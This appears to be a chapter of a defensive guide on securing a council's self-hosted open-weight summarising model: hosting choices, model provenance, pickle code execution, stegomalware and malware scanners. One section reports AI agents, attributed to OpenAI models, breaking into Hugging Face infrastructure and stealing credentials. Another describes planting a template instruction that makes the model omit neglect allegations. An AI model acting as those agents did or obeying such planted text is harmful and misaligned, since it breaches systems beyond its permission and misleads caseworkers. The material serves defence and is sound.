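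Being able to leave a provider matters for security as well as for commercial reasons. In its risk analysis for the Paris summit, ANSSI suggests asking whether the contract has a reversibility clause, which gives the customer the right to take its data back and leave, and whether there would be enough time and transfer capacity to do so. Open weights are easy to move. Copying the council's 64 GB takes about an hour and a half at 100 megabits per second, and the council can keep a spare copy from the start.

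BSI warns that customers who depend on outside companies may have no control over whether a model remains available and no say in how it develops, and that they often get too little information to assess the risks. The council can keep a model available by holding a copy of the weights, but it still has no say in the training and may know no more about the training data than a provider's customers do.

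Open weights also carry a security risk. ANSSI advises organisations to consider protecting a model's weights, partly because an attacker who knows them may be able to attack more effectively. Anyone can download the council's model and try different wordings in private until one makes the model drop a fact from its summary. An attacker could do the same on a closed service, but the provider might notice. The harm is limited as long as caseworkers also read the original files.

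### When a provider's service is safer

A well-run provider may be better at protecting a small organisation's data than the organisation itself. In the Paris risk analysis, ANSSI and its partners describe an attack on an AI system's hosting infrastructure as "plausible and critical", whereas they say that poisoning a model's training data takes attackers significant effort. A small council that hosts its own model becomes responsible for defending that infrastructure. It may be moving its files from a company with a large security team to three staff who also have other duties. In June 2026, the Five Eyes agencies warned that attackers are exploiting new flaws faster and faster, which makes slow patching more dangerous.

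Providers have weaknesses too. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that AI systems often collect large amounts of sensitive data, which attracts attackers, and that customers may share a provider's resources. A single break-in could therefore affect many customers. A summariser on the council's internal network is less valuable to attackers, and they cannot reach it directly from the internet. They might still find it after getting into the network another way, such as through a phishing email. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint advisory on deploying AI systems securely* describes AI systems in general as highly valuable targets and warns that state actors may try to use them to steal sensitive information.

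The available figures do not show whether self-hosting or using a third-party service is safer. Besides the survey result on AI-related leaks, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners mention several prominent data leaks in 2025 that came from compromised third-party services, but they give no comparable figure for organisations that self-host. Leaks at small organisations are also less likely to become well known, or even to be noticed.

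The council can learn more by asking where its case files are now. If an outside company already hosts its case-management system, a summarising service from the same company would add fairly little exposure. If the council keeps the files in its own data centre, with staff who patch the servers promptly, one more server would be a modest addition. The worst choice would be to set up its first server for sensitive data just to run a language model.

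A provider's service makes most sense for an organisation that has nobody to install urgent updates, handles only moderately sensitive data and can get a good contract. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest contract terms that restrict training on the organisation's data, keep that data in a separate cloud location, allow audits and guarantee continuity. David C and Paul J suggest asking whether the vendor's researchers or partners can see the data, and under what conditions its employees can view queries. A small council may not be able to negotiate its own terms, but it can compare providers' standard ones.

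Ireland's national cyber security centre wrote *Secure AI Adoption 2026* (NCSC-IE, 2026) for public bodies, and intends it to be accessible to smaller ones without specialist AI security staff. Such guidance makes it easier to see what needs doing, but someone still has to install updates, sometimes outside working hours. A body without such a person should be wary of self-hosting, even with clear guidance.

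### The risk analysis that comes first

BSI asks organisations to carry out an individual risk analysis before they build generative AI into their work. In R2, ANSSI recommends one before the training phase, for example with EBIOS Risk Manager, its own method. The council is not training anything, so for its purposes this means before it signs a contract or buys a server. ANSSI lists five subjects for the analysis, and the council could apply them as follows:

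- Everything connected to the model. This includes the case-management system, the software that runs the model and any libraries that software needs.
- The parts that process the organisation's data, especially data in users' queries. Here the query contains the whole case file, so every component that passes on or logs a query also holds case files.
- Who is responsible for what, including subcontractors. The answers differ in each of the three options.
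- The direct and indirect effects of wrong or malicious answers. A caseworker might miss an allegation because the summary left it out.
- The security of the training data. The council can only read what the developer has published about it, unless it fine-tunes the model itself.

The Paris risk analysis is broader. ANSSI and its partners recommend first considering how sensitive the use is, then choosing a system whose complexity, security and openness to audit suit that use. They also list five main ways things can go wrong. Applying these to the council shows how much the choice of host affects.

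| Scenario | What it could mean for the council | What the choice of host changes |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on the hosting infrastructure | Somebody breaks into the server and copies case files | Who has to prevent it, and how well they can |
| Supply-chain attack | The model, or the software that runs it, contains hidden malicious code | Who selects and updates the software, and whose computers the code runs on |
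| Spread through connections to other systems | An attacker gets from the summariser into the case-management system | Little; the number of connections and their permissions matter more |
| Human and organisational failures | Caseworkers trust a wrong summary, or paste files into a public chatbot | Little; training and an approved tool matter more |
| Malfunction in the model's answers | Poisoned training data makes summaries of certain cases unreliable | Nothing, if the model is the same |

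The choice of host therefore greatly affects the risk of an attack on infrastructure, somewhat affects the supply-chain risk, and barely affects the other risks. A council that spends its whole budget on a secure server room would have no money left to train caseworkers or test summaries.

ANSSI and its partners present the paper as a high-level overview and give no probabilities, so the council has to judge how likely each scenario is. Their self-assessment questions help with choosing a host. The questions cover whether a cloud solution is necessary, whether suppliers meet cybersecurity standards, and suppliers' reputation and financial health. Reputation and financial health matter for a service that the council expects to use for years.

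The council should also assess what happens if it does without the tool. The NCSC gives similar advice on using AI to find software flaws, according to Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities*: organisations should first ask what they want to achieve and whether AI is the best way to do it. If the council provides no summariser, overworked caseworkers may turn to public AI tools without the IT department's approval, a practice that ANSSI and its partners call "shadow AI" and warn about.

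In R15, ANSSI recommends keeping a way to work without the AI system in case it fails. This is easy for the council, since caseworkers can go back to reading the files in full. A few hours without the summariser would therefore do no great harm, so the council does not need to pay for a backup server.

### The council's decision

Suppose the council has four IT staff who work office hours, and its case-management system runs in a rented data centre in the same country. The French, British and Canadian advice against putting sensitive data into public chatbots rules them out.

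A provider's service under a business contract would be the quickest option to set up, and the council would not have to do the patching. It would have to rely on the provider's promises about access, training and location, and repeat its tests whenever the provider changed the model. In France, R34 counts against this option unless, perhaps, the service runs in a qualified cloud. The council could reasonably decide that promises are not enough for child protection files but still use the service for planning applications, which are often already public.

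If the council ran the model on its own hardware, it would have the most privacy, and the model would keep working if the internet connection failed. But the four staff would also have to maintain the GPUs, drivers, firmware and cooling. Caseworkers would use the server for about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so it would be idle about three-quarters of the time. This option would suit a council that already had a well-run server room, or one whose files were too sensitive for any outside host.

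A rented server suits this council best, preferably in the data centre that already holds the case files, so no additional company gets access to them. In France the host should have SecNumCloud qualification. In Germany the council could look for a host that meets C5, the cloud security criteria that BSI recommends considering. The council should put the model on a private network with no outgoing internet connection, and it can switch the server off at night to save money and give attackers less time. One of the four staff needs to be responsible for updates, with a deputy for holidays. If the council cannot spare these two people, it should keep the case files out of the project and start with less sensitive documents on a provider's service.

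The council can change hosts later by installing the same weights elsewhere. ANSSI lists a change of hosting among the privileged operations that need approval, so the council should decide at the start who may order one.

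## Choosing a model and a place to download it

The council now needs a model with about 32 billion parameters for its rented server, and it must decide which copy to download. A hub may carry dozens of versions of a popular model, of which the developer uploaded only a few.

### From the developer to the downloaded file

In the simplest case, the developer trains a model and uploads the weights to its own account on a hub, and the council downloads them from there. On Hugging Face, a model's address is the account's name followed by the model's name. This works well as long as the account belongs to the developer and nobody else can change its contents.

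Many versions of a model come from people other than its developer. Two people might each fine-tune the model, one to write better letters and the other to handle longer documents. A third might merge the two versions, typically by averaging their weights, and a fourth might compress the merged model to four bits per parameter. A council that downloaded the final file would be relying on the developer and all four of these people, any of whom could have made a mistake or added something harmful. It might learn about them only from the last uploader's description.

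Compressed copies are popular because they run on cheaper hardware. However, compression changes the file, so the developer's checksums no longer match. The council can't use them to check whether the uploader started from the genuine weights.

Sometimes the developer has no public account to compare with. In 2023, somebody leaked Meta's LLaMA model onto GitHub and Hugging Face, according to *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a report by the British company Plexal and Oxford University's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre. Anyone who downloaded a leaked copy had to trust whoever had uploaded it.

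### Look-alike names, abandoned accounts and stolen logins

An attacker can open an account that looks like someone else's. CipherWatch's *Fake OpenAI Repository on Hugging Face Reached #1 Trending* (2026) describes a project page that used OpenAI's branding and cited research papers and team members that did not exist. The headline gives 244,000 users, but the article describes the download counts as artificially inflated, so there may have been far fewer victims.

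Blockport's *Malicious loader code in Hugging Face repo posed as OpenAI*, apparently about the same page, credits the discovery to the security firm HiddenLayer. The firm found six other projects on Hugging Face with almost identical code. The attackers put the malicious code in accompanying files rather than in the weights, so a copy like this might write excellent summaries in a trial and still infect the server.

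Attackers were using false names before model hubs became popular. Plexal and GCSCC describe a 2022 case in which they uploaded a malicious package called "torchtriton" to a public collection of Python software. The package imitated a genuine component of PyTorch, a widely used AI framework, and stole data from users' machines. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners mention name-confusion attacks in the part of their supply-chain guidance on AI software, so a council that reads only the part on models will miss the warning.

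Impostors can also deceive people who upload models. Prompt Risk DB's *Organization Confusion on Hugging Face* describes how a researcher registered a company's name as an organisation on the site. Employees assumed it was official, joined and uploaded private models, which the researcher could read and alter. The same could happen to the council if it later fine-tuned a model on case files and an employee looked for somewhere to store it. Registering the council's name on the site would make it harder to impersonate, even if the council never uploaded anything.

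A developer that closes down or changes its name may delete its old account. Unless the hub reserves the name, a stranger can then register it and upload a different file at the old address. Software that fetches the model by its address would download the stranger's file. The council can avoid this by keeping its own copy of the model and always installing from that.

An attacker with a stolen login doesn't need a false name. In *It's official, HuggingFace was hacked*, Gülen (2024) reported unauthorised access to Spaces, the part of Hugging Face where people share AI apps. The company suspected that the intruders had accessed members' authentication secrets, which let programs log in on someone's behalf. If one of these secrets allowed uploads, a thief could replace a file in a genuine account without changing the name and reputation that users see.

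### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

An attack on the hub itself could affect many accounts at once. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that a system of AI agents broke into part of the company's infrastructure. The agents got in through the software that processes users' datasets, stole credentials and spread to several internal systems over a weekend.

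Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models were behind the attack, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said the company strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

Hugging Face said it had found no evidence of tampering with public models. It made a stronger claim about its own software, which it said it had "verified clean". It did not say that it had compared every public model with an earlier copy. The disclosure was early, and the company was still working out whether the break-in had affected partners' or customers' data.

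Dubach adds in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the agents gained access to a few code repositories and write permissions. Hugging Face said it found no unauthorised software changes that had reached users. So the agents could have done more damage than they are known to have done.

None of this is a good reason for the council to avoid Hugging Face, since another hub could have similar weaknesses and might take longer to detect an intruder. But the council should look for the developer's checksums somewhere other than the hub, because someone who can replace a model on the hub may also be able to replace the checksum displayed next to it.

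Hugging Face's investigators first tried to analyze the incident with commercial models, but the models' safety guardrails blocked requests containing the attackers' commands. They then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on the company's own machines. Hugging Face now advises defenders to have a capable model that they can host themselves vetted and ready before an incident. This also means they don't have to choose which copy to download in a hurry.

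### How to judge whether a source is trustworthy

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use trusted and reputable providers where possible, and to treat all content from the web as untrusted. These apply at different stages, so the council should choose a reputable developer and then still check the file as if it came from a stranger. Choosing an established supplier didn't protect customers of SolarWinds, a software company that many governments used. In 2020, they received malicious code in a routine update after hackers had broken into the company.

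The agencies don't give a test for "trusted", but they recommend looking for transparency about training data, safety evaluations and bias testing, which is easier to check. Transparency is weak evidence of honesty because an impostor can copy the genuine developer's description.

Popularity is a poor test too, as the fake OpenAI page showed. Security companies offer alternatives. SecurityWeek's *New Scoring System Helps Secure the Open Source AI Model Supply Chain* describes one that Endor Labs built for models on Hugging Face. A score may help the council compare candidates, but the council then has to decide whether to trust the score. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that it can be hard to verify how well AI security tools work, and tell users to assess the tools themselves.

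The council can get further by checking who published the file:

- Start from the developer's own website and follow its link to the hub. A search on the hub itself may lead to an impostor.
- Look up the papers and researchers that the model's page cites. The fake OpenAI page would have failed this check.
- See how long the account has existed and whether anyone has replaced the files since the release.
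- Find out whether the uploader is a named organisation with a contact for security problems.

These checks are quick and catch most impostors. They are less useful when an attacker has stolen the login to a genuine account, and they can't show whether a well-known developer trained hidden behaviour into its model.

There is also little research on which to base a better test. Britain's Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport commissioned a review from the University of Greenwich, *A study of cybersecurity literature on open-source software and AI* (Vasudevan, Piazza and colleagues, 2026), which was published on 7 September 2026. The search found 14,561 academic records, of which 43 met the criteria for inclusion. The team also reviewed 172 records from outside academic publishing, including documents from national cybersecurity authorities, and analysed GitHub and Hugging Face.

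The review concluded that much is still unknown, above all about the "upstream governance" of open-source AI, which broadly means how people manage models before others download them. The council would need to know this to judge a source. The small number of included studies doesn't by itself prove that researchers have neglected the subject, because a broad search always turns up many irrelevant papers. The review is independent research, not government policy.

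### BSI's selection questions

BSI has a longer list of selection questions. The list was countermeasure M8 in the April 2024 version of its report and became M1 in the January 2025 version. BSI says that organisations "should" develop criteria for choosing a model, which is strong advice in its terminology. It lists 16 points that the criteria "can" include, so each point is optional.

Some of the questions, such as those on liability, make more sense for a company under contract than for a free download. Others work well for the council:

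| BSI's question, in short | Where the council could look |
|---|---|
| What data did the developer use, and does it have legal or security flaws? | The developer's technical report, which may give only broad categories |
| Do all the components come from trusted and secure sources? | The model's page and the list of software it needs |
| How did the developer evaluate the model? | Published test results, then a trial on the council's own kinds of document |
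| How does the developer handle versions? | The history of changes on the hub |
| What may the model process, legally and technically? | The licence, the supported languages and the maximum length of text |
| What has the developer done about invented statements and unwanted bias? | The technical report, then a comparison of summaries with the original files |
| What computing and storage capacity does the model need? | The file size, plus a trial on the rented server |

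The technical report describes the developer's original model, so the published test results may not apply if the council downloads someone else's fine-tuned or compressed version. BSI's list covers who uploaded a particular copy only through its question about trusted sources. Elsewhere in its report, BSI advises developers to evaluate carefully whether a pre-trained model is trustworthy before fine-tuning it but, like the Australian agency, doesn't explain how.

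### What an AI bill of materials would add

An AIBOM could hold the answers to several of these questions in one place. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group sorts the minimum elements of an AIBOM into seven clusters: the AIBOM itself, the whole system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security measures and performance indicators.

The entries about the model would be the most useful to the council. They include the model's producer, exact version, lineage (the models it was developed from) and a hash (a cryptographic checksum) of its weights. The licence entry specifies whether the weights, architecture, data or training are open. For each dataset, the list should record its source, how it was collected, and whether it includes personal or other sensitive information.

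The G7 group also distinguishes the list's author from the model's producer. If a stranger compressed the council's model and wrote an AIBOM for it, the council could see that the information did not come from the developer. A digital signature would show who had signed the list and that nobody had altered it since, but not that its contents were true. If the list's author doesn't have the model file to compute a hash from, the group wants the hash marked as unknown. If the developer kept its training data secret, the stranger's dataset entries would probably be mostly empty.

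Lineage matters most for copies that strangers make. The group's examples of lineage include fine-tuning and distillation but not merging or compression. A more general element, for components largely derived from other components, should cover both. Until a common practice develops, two people might describe the same compressed copy differently.

These lists have moved from a principle to detailed definitions in about three years. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) traces the idea to a 2023 statement by CISA that software bills of materials should include AI models and their data. The G7 set out a general vision in 2025, and its experts then worked out the minimum elements between August 2025 and February 2026. ANSSI expects the resulting document to change as the technology develops.

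The elements are meant to supplement the list for ordinary software. According to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* (2026), a new edition of that list replaces an American one from 2021 and applies to all software, including AI software. A complete list for the council's summariser would therefore cover the model and the programs around it.

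Adoption is harder to measure. In a Plexal and GCSCC survey completed by 18 people from 13 organisations, 78% (about 14 people) said their organisation had limited or partial visibility of its AI supply chain. This suggests that the problem is familiar to people who work with AI, but the sample is too small to show much about how common it is.

The Oxford centre has also interviewed people from the main AIBOM initiatives. GCSCC's *AI Supply Chain* reports its preliminary findings that the initiatives are uncoordinated, though heading in similar directions, and that there is no global repository of AI vulnerabilities. An organisation can look up each component of ordinary software in a public database of known flaws, but a council that learned from an AIBOM which base model it was using might have nowhere to check whether anyone had found a backdoor in it.

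The council may not find a complete AIBOM for either copy on its shortlist, but it can start one itself. A page would be enough to record the developer, base model, exact version, checksum, licence, download address and date, and anyone who altered the weights. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend keeping a registry of model versions that an organisation has verified, tested and approved, and this page could be the council's first entry.

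### Why the council cannot rebuild the model

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend a reproducible build, which would be a stronger check and would also let the council examine the components before combining them. To reproduce a large language model, though, the council would need the training data and the code that processes it, and most developers of open-weight models don't publish all of this.

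Even when a model's source code is public, it may be on a different site from the model. In an Indiana University article, a researcher named Lazarine explains that Hugging Face doesn't provide the source code used to develop and train the models on its platform, so the team studied how to connect those models with code on GitHub.

In any case, the council could not afford to rebuild the model to check it. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six calculations per parameter for each token of text. If the developer trained the 32-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, that would take about 2.9 × 10²⁴ calculations. A GPU that managed 400 trillion calculations a second would need about two million hours. At $2 an hour, the rebuild would cost around $4 million.

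Even then, the result might not match. GPUs working in parallel can add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding, and the small differences grow over a long training run. The rebuilt model could behave much like the original and still have a different checksum. An exact match is possible only if the developer planned for it.

Compression is much easier to repeat. Its simpler forms involve no new training, and the council could do it on a rented machine, often within hours. If an uploader stated which tool, version and settings they had used, the council could compress the developer's weights the same way and compare the two files. A match would be strong evidence that the uploader had added nothing to the weights, but the council would then have its own compressed copy and would not need the uploader's.

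### The council's shortlist

Suppose the council has chosen a model and is deciding between two copies of it. One is the developer's 64 GB release. The other is a 16 GB compressed copy published by an individual under a pseudonym. It has several hundred thousand downloads.

| | Developer's own release | Popular compressed copy |
|---|---|---|
| Who has handled the weights | The developer | The developer and the uploader |
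| How to confirm the account | Follow the link on the developer's website | Difficult, unless the developer links to the copy |
| Which checksums are available | The developer's | The uploader's |
| What is known about quality | The developer's published tests | The same tests of the original, and perhaps some of the compressed copy |
| Who could publish a corrected version | The developer | The uploader, if still active |
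| What it needs to run | A larger GPU, or several | One GPU with 24 GB of memory |

The compressed copy is cheaper to run, and the uploader may know more about compression than the council's four IT staff. If the download count is genuine, the copy has many users, who would probably notice when it wrote nonsense. They would be much less likely to notice a file that stole data or a model that misbehaved only in rare cases.

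The council should choose the developer's release, because it involves one fewer party and the council can check it against the developer's checksums. If the full version is too large for the server, the council should first see whether the developer publishes a compressed version. If not, it can compress the weights itself, using a well-known tool from its official source, and compare summaries from both versions to see how much quality was lost. The stranger's copy might be adequate for an early trial with public documents on a separate machine, but the council should not use it on case files.

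## Checking the model files before loading them

The council has decided to download the developer's own 64 GB release. It should check the files on a separate machine before moving them to any system with access to the case files, because loading a model in an unsafe format can run an attacker's program. Refusing such formats provides most of the protection. Scanners help less, since in recent tests they missed many malicious files and flagged many harmless ones.

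### How loading a pickle file can run a program

To share a model, a developer has to save it in a file that other people's software can load, a process called serialisation. Pickle, a format that comes with the Python programming language, can store almost anything, because a pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object as well as the object's data. It became a standard for AI models after PyTorch, a leading framework for building them, adopted it in 2018, according to *The Art of Hide and Seek* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025).

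Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, describe how Python loads a pickled model. In simplified form:

1. The loading software opens the file, which is often an archive such as a ZIP file, and finds the pickle instructions inside.
2. An interpreter built into Python follows the instructions in order. Most of them create ordinary things like numbers, names and lists.
3. An import instruction fetches a function from the Python software on the computer. In a genuine model, this might be a function that rebuilds a table of weights.
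4. A call instruction runs that function on values from the file, such as the size of the table.
5. A stop instruction ends the process, and the interpreter returns the finished model.

An attacker only has to change what the file imports and calls. The malicious file calls a function that passes commands to the operating system, and supplies the command. The interpreter runs this like any other call, with all the access of the account loading the model. On the council's server, the command could copy case files. The file's other instructions can still rebuild a working model, so caseworkers might get good summaries afterwards.

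Downloading the file does not trigger any of this, but many tools download and load a model in a single command, so the distinction makes little practical difference to their users. This may be why CERT-FR warns of models that install a backdoor as soon as somebody downloads them. The council should download the files first and load them in a separate step.

A safetensors file begins with a list of its tables, giving each one's name, size, type of number and position in the file. The rest of the file is the numbers in those tables, which the loading software copies into memory. The format has no import or call instructions, so if an attacker hid a command among the numbers, the software would treat it as more numbers.

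PyTorch also has a "weights-only" setting for loading pickle files, which has been the default since version 2.6. The software still follows pickle instructions but limits which functions they may use, so the setting offers less protection than its name suggests. In *ShadowPickle* (2026), Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun tested the setting on 3,000 malicious files they had made. It blocked all 2,000 files of two types, but only 39 of the 1,000 that relied on a tampered version of a Python component the setting trusts. For that third type to work, an attacker would also have to get the tampered component onto the computer, for example by packaging it with the model. Some software turns the setting off. Liu and colleagues found that NVIDIA's NeMo toolkit does so to keep its models usable.

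### The agencies' rules on file formats

In R6, ANSSI recommends secure formats such as safetensors and says that organisations should forbid certain insecure ones, such as pickle. It also recommends a strict separation between a model's parameters and any executable code.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners are less strict. They recommend that organisations use formats that cannot execute code, or safe loading settings like PyTorch's, "where possible". They add that these methods rarely have significant downsides.

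If the council wanted a model available only as a pickle file, the joint guidance would allow it to load the file with the weights-only setting. Under R6, it would have to choose another model, or perhaps convert the file to safetensors on a disposable machine and keep only the converted copy.

Other agencies have mostly given their advice by signing joint documents. The British and Canadian agencies signed the joint guidance, and BSI signed the Paris risk analysis, whose checklist also includes secure formats. Australia's Information Security Manual recommends verifying the source and integrity of a model's structure and weights. ANSSI's rule is the most direct and the easiest for a small IT team to apply, because the team doesn't have to judge whether a particular pickle file is dangerous.

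The rule should place very little burden on the council. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories (the pages that hold a model's files) created between July 2025 and June 2026. They found pickle files in 929 (9.3%). Some of these came from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, so even a well-known publisher may use an unsafe format.

*PickleBall* (2025) is less encouraging. It found that downloads from repositories containing pickle files were still rising, and that repositories with both pickle and safetensors versions had 1.70 billion downloads a month. The two findings are compatible, because older repositories often keep a pickle version after the developer adds a safetensors one. The download figures also don't show which version people used. If the council's chosen model comes in both formats, the council should download only the safetensors files and the settings it needs.

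### Scripts, templates and loading software

A safetensors file contains a model's weights but not the code that uses them. If the model's design is common, the software that runs it usually has this code already. Developers of unusual designs often publish their own Python scripts with the weights, and these scripts can do anything a pickle file can.

*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found custom loading code in 36,697 of about 2.1 million Hugging Face repositories, or 1.7%. Most of these repositories were for generating text, which is what the council wants. Transformers, a widely used library for loading models, runs such code only if the user switches on a setting called "trust_remote_code". Many of its users wrongly believe the setting only lets the library read descriptive data.

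The council should leave the setting off, although needing it doesn't make a model malicious, since people load DeepSeek-R1 and other models this way. If a model won't load without the setting, the council can look for loading software that supports the model's design directly, or choose another model. If it does neither, a programmer has to read the scripts, and the council has to keep using the exact version that the programmer read. Running a scanner can't replace reading the scripts. Siddiq and colleagues ran four scanners that Hugging Face or its users rely on, and the scanners reported nothing in the code that runs during loading because they mainly check model files.

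A release also contains a template, which combines the caseworker's request and the case file into the exact text the model receives. An attacker could add a sentence to it telling the model to leave out allegations of neglect, and antivirus software would be unlikely to flag an English sentence. Templates can also contain simple programming commands, so the software running the model should execute them in a restricted mode. The council's staff should read the template and compare it with the developer's documentation. In GGUF, a weights format popular for compressed copies, the template is usually in the same file as the weights, where it is easier to overlook.

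Bugs in the loading software are harder for the council to find. A file can be harmful without containing any code. For instance, it can give a false length that makes a badly written program write data in the wrong part of memory. A program can also have flaws in how it interprets a model's description. In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) found six previously unknown flaws in Keras and Skops, two tools for building and sharing models. Both can store a whole model as a structured description, with no program in the file. The flaws let a malicious description reach powerful functions that were already on the computer.

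One of these attacks only needed an older file format, because Keras ignored its "safe mode" for that format without warning. Google's security team told the researchers not to rely on safe mode as a security boundary, although the Keras developers later fixed the flaw. People had found the name reassuring. In a survey of 53 people who had shared or loaded models, average comfort with a Keras example rose from 4.5 to 7.8 out of 10 when safe mode was on.

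The Keras and Skops results are a good reason to update the loading software before opening a downloaded file, even though they do not apply directly to safetensors, which stores only weights and so leaves the software much less to interpret. The server software that later answers caseworkers' requests also needs updates.

### Malware hidden in the weights

Stegomalware is malicious code hidden in a model's weights or metadata. The council's model has 32 billion 16-bit weights, and changing the last bit of a weight hardly affects its value. An attacker could therefore store 4 GB of data by changing only the last bit of each weight, and the model would probably work almost as well as before.

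The hidden code cannot start itself, because the computer only multiplies and adds the weights when the model writes a summary. Another program has to collect the right bits, put them in order and run the result. Liu and colleagues note that the published methods for hiding malware in weights need a dedicated decoder for this. The decoder could be in a pickle file, in a script that comes with the model, or in other malware on the server. By refusing pickle files and scripts, the council blocks the two easiest ways for an attacker to deliver the decoder with the model.

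The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest that compressing or fine-tuning a model can break up hidden code, though it often makes the model perform somewhat worse. If the council compresses its model to four bits per weight to save memory, it will probably destroy anything hidden in the last bits of the original weights. An attacker who expected this could hide the code in a way that survives compression, so the protection is at best a useful side effect of saving memory.

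### What scans of public hubs have found

Scans of Hugging Face have flagged thousands of files, but confirmed far fewer as malicious. The two most recent scans in the table are by Qin and colleagues and by Siddiq and colleagues. Pradhan and colleagues cite the results of the two older ones.

| What the researchers examined | Method | Flagged | Found malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,859 pickle files in popular repositories (published October 2026) | Collected Hugging Face's own labels, then inspected the "unsafe" files by hand | 2,998 "caution", 21 "unsafe" | None of the 21 |
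| Scripts in 36,697 repositories (published January 2026) | Searched for known malware patterns | 2,562 repositories | No clear case |
| About 760,000 models (before July 2026) | Used a detector built for the study | Not stated | 91 |
| 12,793 models (before July 2026) | Ran the models and recorded what they asked the operating system to do | Not stated | 14 |

Most of the 21 "unsafe" files were image-recognition models that legitimately used a Python function that attackers also use. Qin and colleagues inspected another 685 pickle files for which Hugging Face had no valid scan result, and found nothing malicious in those either. They did not inspect all the files labelled "safe" or "caution", so some of these could be malicious. More than four in five of the pattern matches in scripts were for a 3D graphics file format.

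One of the two older scans found about one malicious model in 8,400, and the other found one in 900. The gap may be due as much to which models were scanned as to how they were scanned. Some of the malicious files may also be researchers' experiments, since both Pradhan and colleagues and Digregorio and colleagues uploaded test attacks to Hugging Face. Files can also be mislabeled. Qin and colleagues removed a model from another team's collection of malicious files after finding that it was harmless.

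These figures suggest that confirmed malware is rare on Hugging Face, at least in the forms that researchers know how to find. They are weaker evidence about other hubs. When Siddiq and colleagues compared five hubs in October 2025, only Hugging Face had comprehensive automatic scanning. A file from a hub without such scanning has no warning label because nobody has checked it.

### How often scanners miss malicious files

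Scanners for pickle files usually read the instructions without running them and compare the functions in the file with a list. ModelScan mainly looks for functions known to be dangerous. Fickling flags any function that is not on a short list of safe ones, and PickleScan combines the two approaches. An attacker can get past a list of dangerous functions by using one that is not yet on it. A short list of safe functions is harder to get past, but legitimate models often need functions that are not on it.

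In 2025, Liu and colleagues tested four scanners, including two on Hugging Face. They identified 22 ways in which common frameworks load pickle data, such as from archives inside other archives. All four scanners missed attacks that used 19 of them. They also found 133 functions that an attacker could exploit, and the best scanner missed 89% of these. Protect AI, which makes that scanner, has since updated it in response to some of the findings.

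Two tests from summer 2026 show that the problem remains. In *Beyond F1*, Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026) at eBay made 170 test files and grouped near-identical ones into 145 families, of which 70 were malicious, 65 were harmless and 10 were deliberately damaged. Pradhan and colleagues used 3,000 harmless models from Hugging Face and 3,000 malicious files of their own.

| Test | Scanner | Malicious items caught | Harmless items flagged |
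|---|---|---|---|
| eBay test, August 2026 | ModelScan | 22 of 70, with no verdict on the other 48 | 0 of 65, with no verdict on 20 |
| eBay test, August 2026 | ModelAudit | 70 of 70 | 60 of 65 |
| eBay test, August 2026 | Fickling | 60 of 70, with no verdict on the other 10 | 50 of 65, with no verdict on the other 15 |
| New attack types, July 2026 | PickleScan | 0 of 3,000 | 0 of 3,000 |
| New attack types, July 2026 | ModelScan | 0 of 3,000 | 0 of 3,000 |
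| New attack types, July 2026 | Fickling | 3,000 of 3,000 | 2,834 of 3,000 |
| New attack types, July 2026 | ModelTracer, which runs the model and watches it | 2,681 of 3,000 | 0 of 3,000 |

Every verdict ModelScan reached in the eBay test was correct, so its score would be perfect if unfinished scans were left out. The council should treat an unfinished scan as a failed check and could then try a second scanner, since ModelAudit and Fickling each caught all 48 malicious families on which ModelScan gave no verdict.

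The zeros for PickleScan and ModelScan come from files that Pradhan and colleagues designed to evade scanners. On an older set of malicious models, mostly from Hugging Face, each scanner caught 84 of 85, though the paper elsewhere gives the size of this set as 64. A scan is therefore a good way to catch familiar malware, but it is much less useful against an attacker who has tested a new file on the same free scanners before uploading it.

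False alarm rates are hard to compare between studies. PickleScan flagged none of the 3,000 harmless models in the July test, but in Qin and colleagues' study it flagged 177 of the 697 harmless files it managed to scan. The two teams used different files and may have treated PickleScan's milder warnings differently. Qin and colleagues also built their own scanner, which has a language model judge how a file uses each suspicious function. It caught all 92 malicious models in their test and flagged only 0.7% of 959 harmless ones. Since they built both the scanner and the test, results from another team would be more convincing.

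Hugging Face's labels can also mislead in another way. Digregorio and colleagues uploaded two working attacks in the Skops format, which none of the site's scanners supported, and the site labelled both "Safe". They also found that the site's pickle scanner relied on file extensions. It flagged a malicious pickle file with a usual extension such as ".pkl", but reported the same file as "not a pickle" when the extension was ".json".

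All this makes ANSSI's ban on pickle more attractive. ModelAudit's false alarms were about harmless files that used custom pickle instructions, which an attacker could also have used. A council that accepts only safetensors can reject every such file instead of having to work out which alarms matter. The tests concentrated on pickle, so they do not show how well scanners handle safetensors. The council would scan mainly to find executable content in a download that should not have any.

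### What checksums and signatures prove

The usual checksum for a model file is a SHA-256 hash, a 64-character code. Changing a single weight produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same code. If the council's code matches the developer's, the council has the same file the developer hashed.

A match with the code shown on the hub may prove only that the download was complete, so the council should take the code from the developer's own website. Comparing copies on two hubs is a weaker check than it seems, because some hubs copy models from others. Siddiq and colleagues report that OpenCSG, a Chinese hub, added a feature for copying models from other hubs in 2024, and its number of repositories jumped.

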